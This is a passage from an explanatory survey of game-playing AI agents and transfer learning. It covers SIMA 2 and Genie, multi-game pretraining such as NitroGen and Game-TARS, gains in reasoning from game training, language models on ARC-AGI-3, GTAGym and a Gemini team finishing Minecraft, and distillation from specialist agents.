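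The same reward model trained SIMA 2 and graded the result, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the reward model scores highly rather than how to do the task. A second experiment provides a more independent check. This time the task setter chose the practice tasks, focusing on SIMA 2's weak points, including ASKA's unusual crafting menu. A person then guided the trained agent through a new game of ASKA, one instruction at a time. The agent got much further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

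After this practice, ASKA no longer counts as an unseen game, so the experiment shows how an agent can become good at a new game rather than how well it plays at first. The result still matters for how quickly one agent could learn new skills, because the loop replaces human recordings with computation. But the agent needs a world where it can fail repeatedly without serious consequences, as it can in games but not in most real-life situations.

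### Worlds made to order

Genie 3, another DeepMind system, could make such worlds easier to supply. This world model generates a 3D scene from a text description or an image and updates it as the user moves around. The team used it to create realistic landscapes and city streets, and found that SIMA 2 could navigate to named places and objects in them, although it had trained only on games and research environments. They give examples from this test but no success rates.

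They did score a second test, in which SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3's city scenes with the self-improvement loop. One task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. Scores rose on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although SIMA 2 hadn't practised in those scenes. This is a small example of transfer from one kind of scene to another, though the tasks were mostly about navigation and Gemini again did the scoring. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that the scenes stay consistent for only about a minute, so longer tasks would have been difficult to test.

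### SIMA since 2025

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a SIMA 3 by early December 2026, though it has continued to improve the worlds its Genie models generate. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor to Genie 3 with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement.

The SIMA 2 team lists long tasks with many steps, short memory, precise control and understanding complicated scenes as unsolved problems. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*, DeepMind is using an offline copy of EVE Online to study long-term planning, memory and continuous learning. Google bought a minority stake in the studio behind the space game, which has run for more than 20 years, in May 2026. Adrian Bolton, who worked on both SIMA agents, says in Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* that the game requires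 skills "that AI has not yet fully mastered".

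## Do more games bring more transfer, within games and beyond them?

SIMA and SIMA 2 each learned from roughly ten environments. Other teams have trained agents on hundreds of games, and one team on more than a thousand. If variety produces transfer, these agents should do better in games they have never played. The cleanest test would be to train identical networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 games, for the same total amount of play, and compare them in one unseen game. DeepMind ran a similar test with AdA's generated tasks and found that a larger pool helped. Nobody seems to have done this with commercial games, so the evidence comes from less direct comparisons.

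### Forty-one Atari games in one network

*Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) describes an early test on Atari. Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which outscored Gato in Atari, learned 41 games from about a billion recorded experiences, ranging from beginner to expert play. The network distinguishes good play from bad by the return (the score still to come), which it learns to predict. Suppose that in one position most recorded players moved left and later scored 5 points, while a few moved right and scored 300. A network that simply imitated the players would usually move left. This one moves right, because it first predicts a return, with a bias towards high ones, and then picks the action that goes with it.

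Its combined score across the 41 games was about human level. This was nearly twice the score of other multi-game methods and comparable to that of 41 specialists, each trained on one game. Larger networks scored higher, with no sign of the gains levelling off.

The team then fine-tuned the network on a small amount of play from each of five other Atari games. It consistently scored higher than networks pretrained in other ways, a more encouraging result than Gato's in Boxing. But this experiment compares methods of pretraining, so it doesn't show whether pretraining on 41 games was better than pretraining on ten.

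### NitroGen: a thousand games, and what "52%" means

Imitation needs recordings that include the player's actions, and these are expensive. Gato, SIMA and Lumine, an agent for 3D open worlds, all depended on demonstrations from people or on play by other trained agents. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper source, videos posted by players who show a small picture of their gamepad on screen with the pressed buttons lit up. The team collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a vision model that read the buttons with 96% accuracy. They dropped stretches in which the player did little, because a network trained on them did nothing too often. They masked the gamepad picture so that the network couldn't read the actions from it.

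The remaining 40,000 hours come from more than 1,000 games. The data is somewhat less varied than the number of games suggests, since 15 games supply over 1,000 hours each and more than 200 supply less than an hour. Action role-playing games make up over a third of the total.

The resulting agent, NitroGen, has 500 million parameters. It takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions while the game is paused. It has no memory of earlier frames, takes no instructions and can't plan. Without fine-tuning, it completed between 38% and 62% of its test tasks on average, depending on the type of game and task. However, its training data may have included the test games.

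The team tested transfer on two games, a 3D action RPG and a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels). For each test, they left the game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the network on recordings of it. They compared this network with an identical one trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computing.

| Held-out game and test | From scratch | With pretraining | Relative gain |
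|---|---|---|---|
| Action RPG, combat (30 hours of recordings) | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
| Action RPG, navigation (30 hours) | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Action RPG, game-specific tasks (30 hours) | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |
| Roguelike (60 hours) | 48.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Roguelike (120 hours) | 57.8% | 65.6% | 13% |
| Roguelike (240 hours) | 76.0% | 81.0% | 7% |

The paper's headline claim, a gain of "up to 52%", comes from the first row:

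relative gain = (73.3 − 48.3) / 48.3 = 52%

The "up to" figure is the best of six results, and in absolute terms the gain is 25 percentage points. Both networks trained on 30 hours of the game, so the figure measures how much more a pretrained network learns from the same recordings, not how well it plays zero-shot.

For the roguelike, 60 more hours of recordings of the game itself helped more than pretraining on over 40,000 hours of about a thousand other games. Doubling the roguelike recordings from 60 to 120 hours raised the score of the network trained from scratch by 9.7 points, while pretraining on the other games raised the score by 4.9.

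Magne and colleagues think the action RPG benefited more because the pretraining data contained many similar games. That would also explain the small gain on game-specific tasks. SIMA showed the same pattern in a held-out game, where it could apply skills common to many games but not those specific to that game.

### Game-TARS: from other games to Minecraft

ByteDance's agent Game-TARS learned from fewer games than NitroGen but from a wider range of material. According to *Game-TARS* (2025), its training data totaled over 500 billion tokens, including more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games. The rest included questions about images, programming, web research and desktop software use. The agent started as a general-purpose language model and acts through the keyboard and mouse. Many human players spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, and the team matched their words to their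 actions so that the agent learned to reason only at important moments.

A player who walks forward for three seconds holds the same key for dozens of steps. In such recordings, over 90% of actions repeat the previous one, so a network can predict them very well by never changing its mind. Game-TARS counteracts this by giving each step a weight in the training loss:

weight = (1/2)^(k − 1)

where k is the number of steps in a row with the same action. A new action counts fully, its first repetition counts half, and the next a quarter. In a trial, this lowered the network's overall accuracy at predicting human actions from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy on changes of action from 12% to 39%. It also played better.

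The study comes closer than NitroGen's to isolating the effect of other games. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and non-game tasks raised it to 72%. The 23-point gain from other games is strong positive transfer. But the added data increased the amount of training as well as its variety, and the team did not compare the result with training on the same number of tokens from only a handful of games.

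The Minecraft tests used tasks and starting worlds kept out of training, but in a game already familiar to the agent. To test unfamiliar games, the team chose four simple browser games: a race, a jumping game, an endless run and a flight through obstacles. Game-TARS beat first-time human players in the jumping and flying games and came close to them in the other two. The comparison was generous to the agent. It took the agent's best score from at least five runs, so one lucky run was enough, and compared it with the best score among at least four people. The game also paused while the agent computed its next action, and the tests in two of the games lasted only 20 seconds. The agent did play these games zero-shot, but the tests measure reflexes and basic control much more than the ability to learn a complicated game.

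### From one Mario game to another

*Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on very little variety. It started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that handles text and images, and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 frames from walkthrough videos of Super Mario Land, with descriptions and suggested moves written by a stronger model. It then used reinforcement learning on five levels of the game. The reward at each turn was the distance Mario had moved to the right.

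After tens of millions of turns, the model got 5.6 times as far into these levels as before training, and covered about 65% of their length on average. In Super Mario Bros., a different game in the same series, it got 1.23 times as far as the untrained model, averaged over 32 levels. This is zero-shot transfer, but only a small part of the improvement carried over. Some of that gain may come from habits that help in both games, such as running right and jumping often.

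Transfer to other levels of Super Mario Land was much better. Odysseus improved on the original model by 41.5% from 50 hand-picked positions in five levels that the reinforcement learning hadn't used, and by 32.2% from 50 such positions in the levels it had. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over fully to the other levels, although the walkthrough frames had come from all ten.

The model's earlier training on text and images helped too. In one part of the game, the model needed about half as much practice as a conventional game-playing network trained from scratch, even though that network had simplified controls.

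### Can games improve mathematics?

SIMA 2 scored lower in mathematics after its gameplay training. Odysseus trained on tens of millions of turns of Mario, and its general abilities apparently changed little. Its score rose from 69.0% to 70.8% on university-level questions with images, fell from 54.6% to 53.5% on visual mathematics, and stayed at 71.1% on questions about real-world photographs.

Other studies tried to improve reasoning through games, and had more success. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a method called ViGaL to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on two small games. In Snake, the model names the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it judges whether an object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees between two pictures. The training included no mathematics problems.

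| Type of test | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about pictured 3D scenes | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| University-level questions | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| General vision | 72.4 | 72.2 |

The gains depended on learning to play well. They almost disappeared when the team rewarded randomly chosen moves in Snake. Imitation learning on the same Snake data lowered the mathematics score to 38.0.

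But the training did involve some mathematics. The Snake prompts included advice such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances, the number of squares across plus the number up or down. Training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with this advice and by 0.3 without it. The gains in geometry and 3D scenes depended less on the advice, and the 3D score still rose by over 25 points without it.

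Xie and colleagues also report that ViGaL beat a mathematics-trained model by 28.7 points in geometry. The mathematics-trained model scored 53.1 on one of the two sets of geometry problems, slightly above ViGaL, but 3.8 on the other. The 3.8 looks more like a problem with answer format than a lack of geometry ability.

ViGaL's total score over seven unseen Atari games was nearly double the original model's, but Ms. Pac-Man alone accounts for 70% of the increase, and the Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

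*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on text games without human examples. The model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. The average score of one 4-billion-parameter model across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. The team found the same habits of reasoning in the model's games and its mathematics. The model split problems into cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values, which is useful in poker, in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions.

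Later work has found similar gains. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 game tasks drawn as grids of text characters. The model then scored 63.5% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, and outperformed versions of the same model trained on mathematics or code. Reasoning Gym includes puzzles and games, so it is closer to the training tasks than geometry is to Snake.

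These studies offer only modest support for training on more games, because a single game gave most of the benefit. In ViGaL, training on both games gave an average of 53.9 in mathematics and geometry, against 52.8 for Rotation alone and 51.6 for Snake alone. In SPIRAL, training on three games gave 44.5, against 43.4 for Kuhn poker alone.

### A new skill, or better use of an old one?

Models that score higher in mathematics after training on games haven't necessarily learned any mathematics from the games. Their earlier training had already included a great deal of it. Practice at games might have taught them to work step by step, check their results and give answers in the required form, all of which would help them use what they already knew.

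SPIRAL's own results suggest that this accounts for much of its gain. The 10.5-point improvement was in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to answer questions. Two models that had already had such training improved by only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base model was also oddly bad at games. It won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against a Gemini model, while random moves won 24.5%. Its results in three games outside SPIRAL's training are still more telling:

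| Model | Average win rate in three unseen games |
|---|---|
| Base model | 19% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 66% |
| Base model trained on any one SPIRAL game | 69% |
| Base model trained on all three SPIRAL games | 72% |

An instruction-tuned model, which has learned to follow requests and answer questions, did almost as well without SPIRAL's training as the game-trained models did. Most of the game-trained models' improvement over the base model therefore probably came from a general ability to respond sensibly, which a model can learn without games.

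*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Learning from a program that searches ahead in games raised a base model's win rate in held-out games from 15% to 45% and its average mathematics score from 24.1 to 36.6. The mathematics scores of a larger model that already reasoned before answering had little room to rise.

A model's score can sometimes rise without any training, while its knowledge stays the same. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers started a base model's answer with a short piece of text, such as a line break and "Okay". Openings chosen for mathematics raised four models' programming scores by 4 to 18 percentage points. The method did little for some other models, so it can't explain every gain from training on games.

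Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps to separate the two explanations. If it solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

Training that only makes the model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve can multiply its single-attempt score, but can't raise its 32-attempt score by much. A large rise in the 32-attempt score suggests that the model can now solve problems it could almost never solve before.

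*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a rise of this kind. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on logic puzzles alone, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 36% of a set of very hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16%. This is the best evidence here that puzzles can extend what a model can do, although the model may already have had the necessary skills and almost never used them together. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that researchers still actively debate whether reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities.

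Part of a skill may transfer while the rest does not. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compares a model trained on a mixture of artificial tasks with one given narrower training. The model trained on the mixture did better on five harder sets of mathematics problems because it more often kept track of a problem's structure, such as the full set of a number's divisors. The narrowly trained model was better at long, mechanical calculation and scored higher on an easier set. The study concludes that an approach to problems can transfer from other domains, but applying it accurately still takes practice in the domain itself. NitroGen's weak gains on game-specific tasks are consistent with this conclusion.

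### Invented worlds and real searches

Agents can also practise safely outside games. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a world model that works in text. Given a command or a search query, it predicts what a computer terminal, search engine or app would return. A second model can then practise with these predicted responses.

To train a search agent, the team built 1,000 fictional settings, each with a database of several hundred made-up facts. One setting is a 2029 ranking of smartphones, with real brands but imaginary models. The agent can't already know the answers, so it has to search for them. The team also instructed the world model to leave the full answer out of the search results, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found.

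The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, which involves filling in tables with facts from the real web. Its score for individual table entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A copy that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6. Real search results often contain the answer, so the copy learned to open fewer pages, while the agent trained on fiction learned to open more. A much larger model improved only from 70.1 to 74.0, which again suggests that this practice helps weaker models most.

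Invented experience doesn't always help. In another experiment, agents practised using software tools in simulation. Ordinary simulation lowered their score on one test from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator also had detailed background information and instructions to introduce problems such as errors and missing results.

The agent practised fictional searches and got better at real ones, so this is transfer to a new environment rather than to a new kind of skill. The team also trained a model only to predict how environments respond, not to act in them, and it then did better as an agent on all seven tests, including three of a kind absent from the prediction training. Its score on one of those three, which covers everyday digital work, rose from 53.6 to 64.9. When the model made explicit predictions while working in a terminal, 78% were correct, up from 70%, so better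 prediction probably explains some of the gain.

### The results on the five steps

| Agent or method | Result | Step of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | About human level across 41 trained Atari games | 2 |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Better than other pretraining in five new games | Partial 4: needed fine-tuning |
| NitroGen | 5% to 52% relative gain in two held-out games | Partial 4: needed fine-tuning |
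| Game-TARS | Minecraft success up from 42% to 65% with data from other games | 3 |
| Game-TARS | Ahead of new human players in two of four browser games | 4, in short and simple games |
| Odysseus | 41.5% improvement in other levels of Super Mario Land | 3 |
| Odysseus | 23.1% further in Super Mario Bros. | 4, in a closely related game |
| Odysseus | General abilities about level | No support for 5 |
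| ViGaL | Mathematics up 2.9 points, geometry up 12.3 | 5 |
| SPIRAL | Reasoning up 10.5 points in a base model, 1.4 to 2.0 in models with further training | 5, probably in large part better use of existing skill |
| GlyphBench | Ahead of mathematics and code training on Reasoning Gym | 5, though the test includes puzzles and games |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Real search score up from 34.0 to 50.3 after fictional practice | Closest to 4: the same skill in a new environment, without games |

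## How do general-purpose language models do in unfamiliar games?

Nearly all the agents described so far learned by practising in games or simulators, or by copying others who had. An alternative is to take a general-purpose model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, trained mainly on text, images and code, and connect it to a game it wasn't built to play. Software called a harness gives the model a screenshot or a written description, keeps some record of earlier play, and turns each reply into moves. If a model can learn an unfamiliar game this way, broad competence doesn't require practice at hundreds of other games.

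### Togelius's objection

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI still can't play unfamiliar games well. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their forecast that a language model playing a game it hasn't seen would meet "almost certain failure". Togelius had also updated an older game benchmark to test language models. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he says of their results, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

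NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the argument that each successful method depends on something a new game doesn't provide. Reinforcement learning needs millions or billions of plays, and the agent overfits to what it practised, so moving things on the screen or changing their colours can make it fail. The planning programs used for chess and Go are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator to try out moves, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models need neither the practice nor the simulator, but when they do well in a famous game, it is often because people have built tools for that game that interpret its state, manage the model's memory and carry out its actions. Without these tools, their performance drops sharply.

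This objection is hard to answer with a high score alone. If engineers write special tools for a game and a model then wins it, the engineers did part of the adapting. Agents that had mastered the original Atari games failed at versions altered by Blüml and colleagues, which supports the point about overfitting.

The evidence on speed is weaker. Popular Science reports that a curiosity-driven agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even wholly new mechanics in under ten hours. But finishing a game is different from working out its mechanics, and 37 hours is not an unreasonable time to spend on a game.

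Togelius and colleagues propose a demanding standard, under which an AI system should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam (a large online shop for PC games) or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on those games and only as much playing time as a person would need. They make one exception to their pessimism, for programming. They argue that it is a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback from testing, and that AI systems have effectively mastered it.

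### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzle games Onoda and colleagues used to test world models, tests the objection fairly directly. Its designers made new environments for it, so no walkthroughs existed when it appeared. Players have to explore, form a model of how the environment works, infer the goal, and plan, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game in an earlier preview version had 8 to 10 levels, and that every level introduced new mechanics.

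The test also counts the actions a player uses, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats as a measure of how efficiently the player learns. A program that tries every possible action may eventually finish a game, but it will look inefficient compared with a person.

At the launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve all the environments and that the most capable models of the time scored under 1%. The paper added that AI systems struggled to perform consistently without a lot of external scaffolding, much as Togelius and colleagues would have predicted.

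By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

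The adapted setup therefore raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points. A harness can make this much difference because it controls what information the model retains. In a game with hidden rules, a model that doesn't retain what it has tried will use up actions repeating it.

*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks based on the crime game Grand Theft Auto V, first with a simple record of at most the last ten exchanges, and then with OpenAI's Codex harness, which keeps a longer history and condenses it automatically. All six did better with Codex, by 0.9 to 10 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra gained most in stopping a moving vehicle, going from 5% to 41%. In one chase, it recalled that an approach had been blocked and tried another.

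Condensing the history can also do harm. The model Kimi K3 correctly identified a rooftop as its goal, but switched to a driving goal after its history was condensed.

The 100% result may count against Togelius and colleagues. Game-specific scaffolding probably doesn't explain it, because the setup, as ARC Prize describes it, was adapted to a family of models rather than to particular games.

Even on the standard setup, scores of 70% and 79% are far from almost certain failure. However, *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier ARC tests became open to overfitting as developers trained on data aimed at them, and we can't tell from the November scores how much the models had practised on similar puzzles. The games are also small, and they look very similar and have similar controls. They provide evidence for the fourth step, a new environment, but they are much simpler than the games on Steam.

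### Four Gemini agents finish Minecraft

The Minecraft run that Engadget reported tests endurance more than novelty. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a Gemini 4 coding agent into a newly generated world with the sole objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They gave the agents no strategy or roles. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

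The agents never saw the game. Each one controlled its character through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent writes a short JavaScript program, such as one that walks to a location and mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks.
2. The program runs until it finishes or reaches a time limit. The median was 33.5 seconds.
3. The agent reads the text that comes back, such as its position, health and inventory, or an error message.
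4. It writes the next program.

One calculation shows what this makes possible. To reach the dragon, players have to find an underground stronghold, and an item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one when thrown. An agent threw two eyes from different places, **P₁** and **P₂**, and recorded each eye's position every 0.05 seconds to get the directions **u₁** and **u₂**. The stronghold should lie where the two lines cross:

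**P₁** + t₁**u₁** = **P₂** + t₂**u₂**

This gives two equations, one for each map coordinate, which is enough to find the unknown distances t₁ and t₂. The calculated position was 43 metres from the portal room, after a flight line of nearly 1.3 kilometres.

The agents also built up a set of tools. Early on, one of them found a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and warned the others, and a function with the fix appears in 655 of the later programs. They kept shared notes and recovered one another's belongings. When one agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, it and a teammate each sent the exact location to a third agent, which collected the eyes two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

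The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours, about half of the run, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Of all the agents' programs, 22% ended in an error. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time and otherwise stood waiting for its agent to read and think, which probably hurt its chances against monsters.

Several conditions made the task easier than ordinary play. The game was set to Easy, so monsters did less damage and hunger couldn't kill. Mineflayer exposes blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and a plugin plans walking routes. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, the first they tried, so the success rate is unknown. Human players take a median of 45 hours to finish the game. The run took 27 hours, but with four characters, which adds up to about 109 hours of play.

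The model calls made to reach the win cost about $520 at Gemini's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price. The whole session, including an observing agent and a further day of play, cost about $810 at the introductory price or $1,620 at the standard price.

Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects from September 2026 that had already killed the dragon with AI. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other paired a planning model with a second model that chose actions, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a world known to suit fast completion. The claim to be first therefore depends on using no tools written for the game beyond the standard library and not choosing the world in advance. The Claude run was harder in some ways, because it had only one player and stronger monsters.

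The result partly supports Togelius's objection and partly counts against it. Mineflayer, which people wrote, interprets the game's state and carries out actions, two of the three jobs on the list of game-specific scaffolding. But the agents wrote everything above that level themselves, whereas DreamerV3 needed a separate training run just to reach diamonds. Mineflayer in effect turned Minecraft into a programming task, the one kind of game that Togelius and colleagues think AI has mastered. That exception could include many other games that have good programming interfaces.

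### Why playing through code is a different test

Playing from the screen adds problems of perception and speed that Mineflayer removes. A program using Mineflayer can request the exact coordinates of every nearby creature, while a model looking at a screenshot has to find each creature and judge its distance. A large model may also take seconds to respond, and in a real-time game a character can fall off a platform in that time. A program, once written, can check the game many times a second and react without waiting for the model.

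Chen and colleagues directly measured the effect of delay. Their game normally pauses while the model thinks. When they let the game run during that time, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the 3D tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. The model still completed every task that involved walking to a destination or moving through a building, but its success rate at following, stopping or escaping from other characters fell to zero. Tasks that didn't require a quick response were hardly affected, so the drop was not due to a general loss of ability.

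The model scored higher when it saw the screen more often. With the game again paused while the model thought, shortening the longest permitted key press from one second to half a second raised the score from 62.1% to 66.3%, but the model had to process about 2.6 times as much input.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated the difficulty of using the controls from the other difficulties of playing a game. It tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Some models had to produce raw mouse and keyboard commands. Others chose named actions such as "move forward", which software translated into key presses, and several models were tested both ways. With either interface, the models worked from screenshots and the game paused between actions. The models often made real progress, but they fell far short of human players and did not succeed reliably. The bottlenecks were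 similar for both interfaces, so awkward controls are probably not the main obstacle. The models were weakest at basic timing, navigation, and long tasks that needed coordination.

*GameWorld* dates from April 2026 and tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The same goes for untuned Gemini's low scores in SIMA's games.

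### Where newer models still fail

*GTAGym*, from November 2026, tested newer models. Chen and colleagues broke 75 of Grand Theft Auto V's story missions into short tasks and rebuilt 103 of those tasks in a simpler 3D city, where software can check the outcome. Another 47 tasks involve aiming at targets in images from the game. The models receive screenshots and use a keyboard and mouse. GPT-6 Astra did best, and the table gives its results with the Codex harness and the game paused while the model thinks.

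| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100% | 100% |
| Moving through buildings | 100% | 100% |
| Following a target | 94.4% | 100% |
| Driving on roads | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Stopping a moving vehicle | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Escaping pursuers | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Flying | 8.3% | 45.8% |
| All 150 tasks | 70.9% | 89.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol came close to this overall, with 66.9%, but the other four models scored between 33% and 42%. The weak results all came from tasks in which something keeps moving. In one flying task, the model reached the runway and reduced the throttle, but raised the nose too late to prevent a crash. In chases, it hit the other vehicle and then kept accelerating instead of braking to block the way.

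Chen and colleagues also classified the first mistake in each of 565 attempts. Most (63.2%) were errors of control, such as holding a key too long or failing to adjust as the situation changed, rather than errors of seeing or planning. GPT-6 Astra recovered from such errors within ten decisions about two thirds of the time, while the four weaker models did so about a quarter of the time. Much of its lead may come from recovering from mistakes as well as making fewer of them.

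Perception is a larger problem in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. Models can't make control errors on it because it isn't a game. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

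An error rate of a few per cent matters more in a game than in an exam, because a game requires so many judgements. If a model reads each screen correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of reading 100 screens in a row without a mistake is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Few games punish every mistake, which is why recovery counts for so much.

Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning on 50 generated walking tasks. Its success rate on held-out walking tasks rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. It also improved at climbing and at tasks in water, but its success rate stayed at zero for flying and stopping vehicles, and it got worse at shooting. On 100 tasks in the real Grand Theft Auto V, its success rate rose from 15% to 23%. As with SIMA and NitroGen, training helped mostly on tasks that required skills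 used in the training tasks.

### Does it matter that the games are famous?

Minecraft is among the most written-about games, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini had extensive knowledge of both the game and Mineflayer. After 1 hour and 42 minutes, the agents lit a portal to the Nether, a region they needed to visit but that a newcomer wouldn't know existed. The researchers see the run as a test of whether a model can turn such knowledge into working programs and teamwork over a day, not whether it can play a game it has never seen.

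But knowing about a game is not enough to play it well. The dragon regains health from crystals on top of tall pillars, which any guide to the fight would mention. The agents identified the crystals as the problem only about 21 hours into the run, almost eight hours after they had opened the portal to the dragon's lair. Until then, they had not used whatever Gemini had learned about the crystals in training. *GameWorld* gives similar evidence. Its games include Tetris, Pac-Man, Minesweeper and 2048, and each prompt explained the rules, but the models still played far worse than people.

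In ARC-AGI-3, models did well without any guide to the games. A game therefore doesn't have to be famous for models to succeed at it, and fame doesn't guarantee that they will. Across these tests, the game's interface and pace seem to matter at least as much as its fame. Models do well when they can read the state of the game exactly and take their time, and badly when they have to judge movement from pictures. The tests used models of different ages, so their results aren't directly comparable.

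A better test would keep the same model and the same Mineflayer library but change Minecraft's recipes, monsters and final boss, so that any guides the model remembered would be wrong. If the agents still won in a similar time, prior knowledge would explain little of their success. None of these results meets Togelius's standard, which is harder still because it covers a hundred different games and rules out earlier training on them.

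## How can separate expert skills be combined in one agent?

General-purpose models can attempt almost any game but are still weak at some, while specialist programs have played superhuman chess for decades. Engineers can combine the two by training one network to copy the specialists, or by training it on all the tasks together with reinforcement learning. They can also keep each specialist as a separate program that a general model calls. How much of a specialist's skill the combined agent keeps depends partly on whether that skill comes from the specialist's network or from the calculations it makes during play.

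### Copying a specialist's choices

A common loss for distillation compares the student network's probability for each action with the teacher's. For one situation, it is

loss = Σₐ student(a) · ln(student(a) / teacher(a))

added up over the possible actions *a*. This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a character is running towards a gap, and the teacher would jump with a probability of 0.9 and wait with a probability of 0.1. A student that gives each action 0.5 has a loss of

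0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

If training raises the student's probability of jumping to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.04. This loss uses the probabilities of all the actions, whereas behaviour cloning would use only the action the teacher took. In a language model, the "action" is the next token, so the student gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end of a long answer.

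The loss depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the teacher passes a tree on the left or the right with equal probability, while the student goes left 99% of the time. The loss above is 0.64. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a language model for engineering, swaps student and teacher in the formula, which gives 1.61 in this example. Compared with the swapped version, the loss above penalizes a student less for settling on one good option, but more for often doing something the teacher almost never does.

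### The teacher's situations and the student's own

A student can learn from recordings of the teacher, as Gato did, but these cover only situations the teacher encountered. If the student makes an unusual move on 1% of steps, it has an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 steps. It may then face a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make further mistakes that take it even further from the recorded situations.

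The remedy is to let the student act and ask the teacher what it would have done. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses DAgger, a method of this kind, to train small networks to copy game-playing programs written by a language model. The program makes every move in the first of seven rounds. Its share of the moves then halves each round, reaching 1/64 in the last, and the student makes the rest. The program labels every situation with the move it would choose, even when the student is the one playing.

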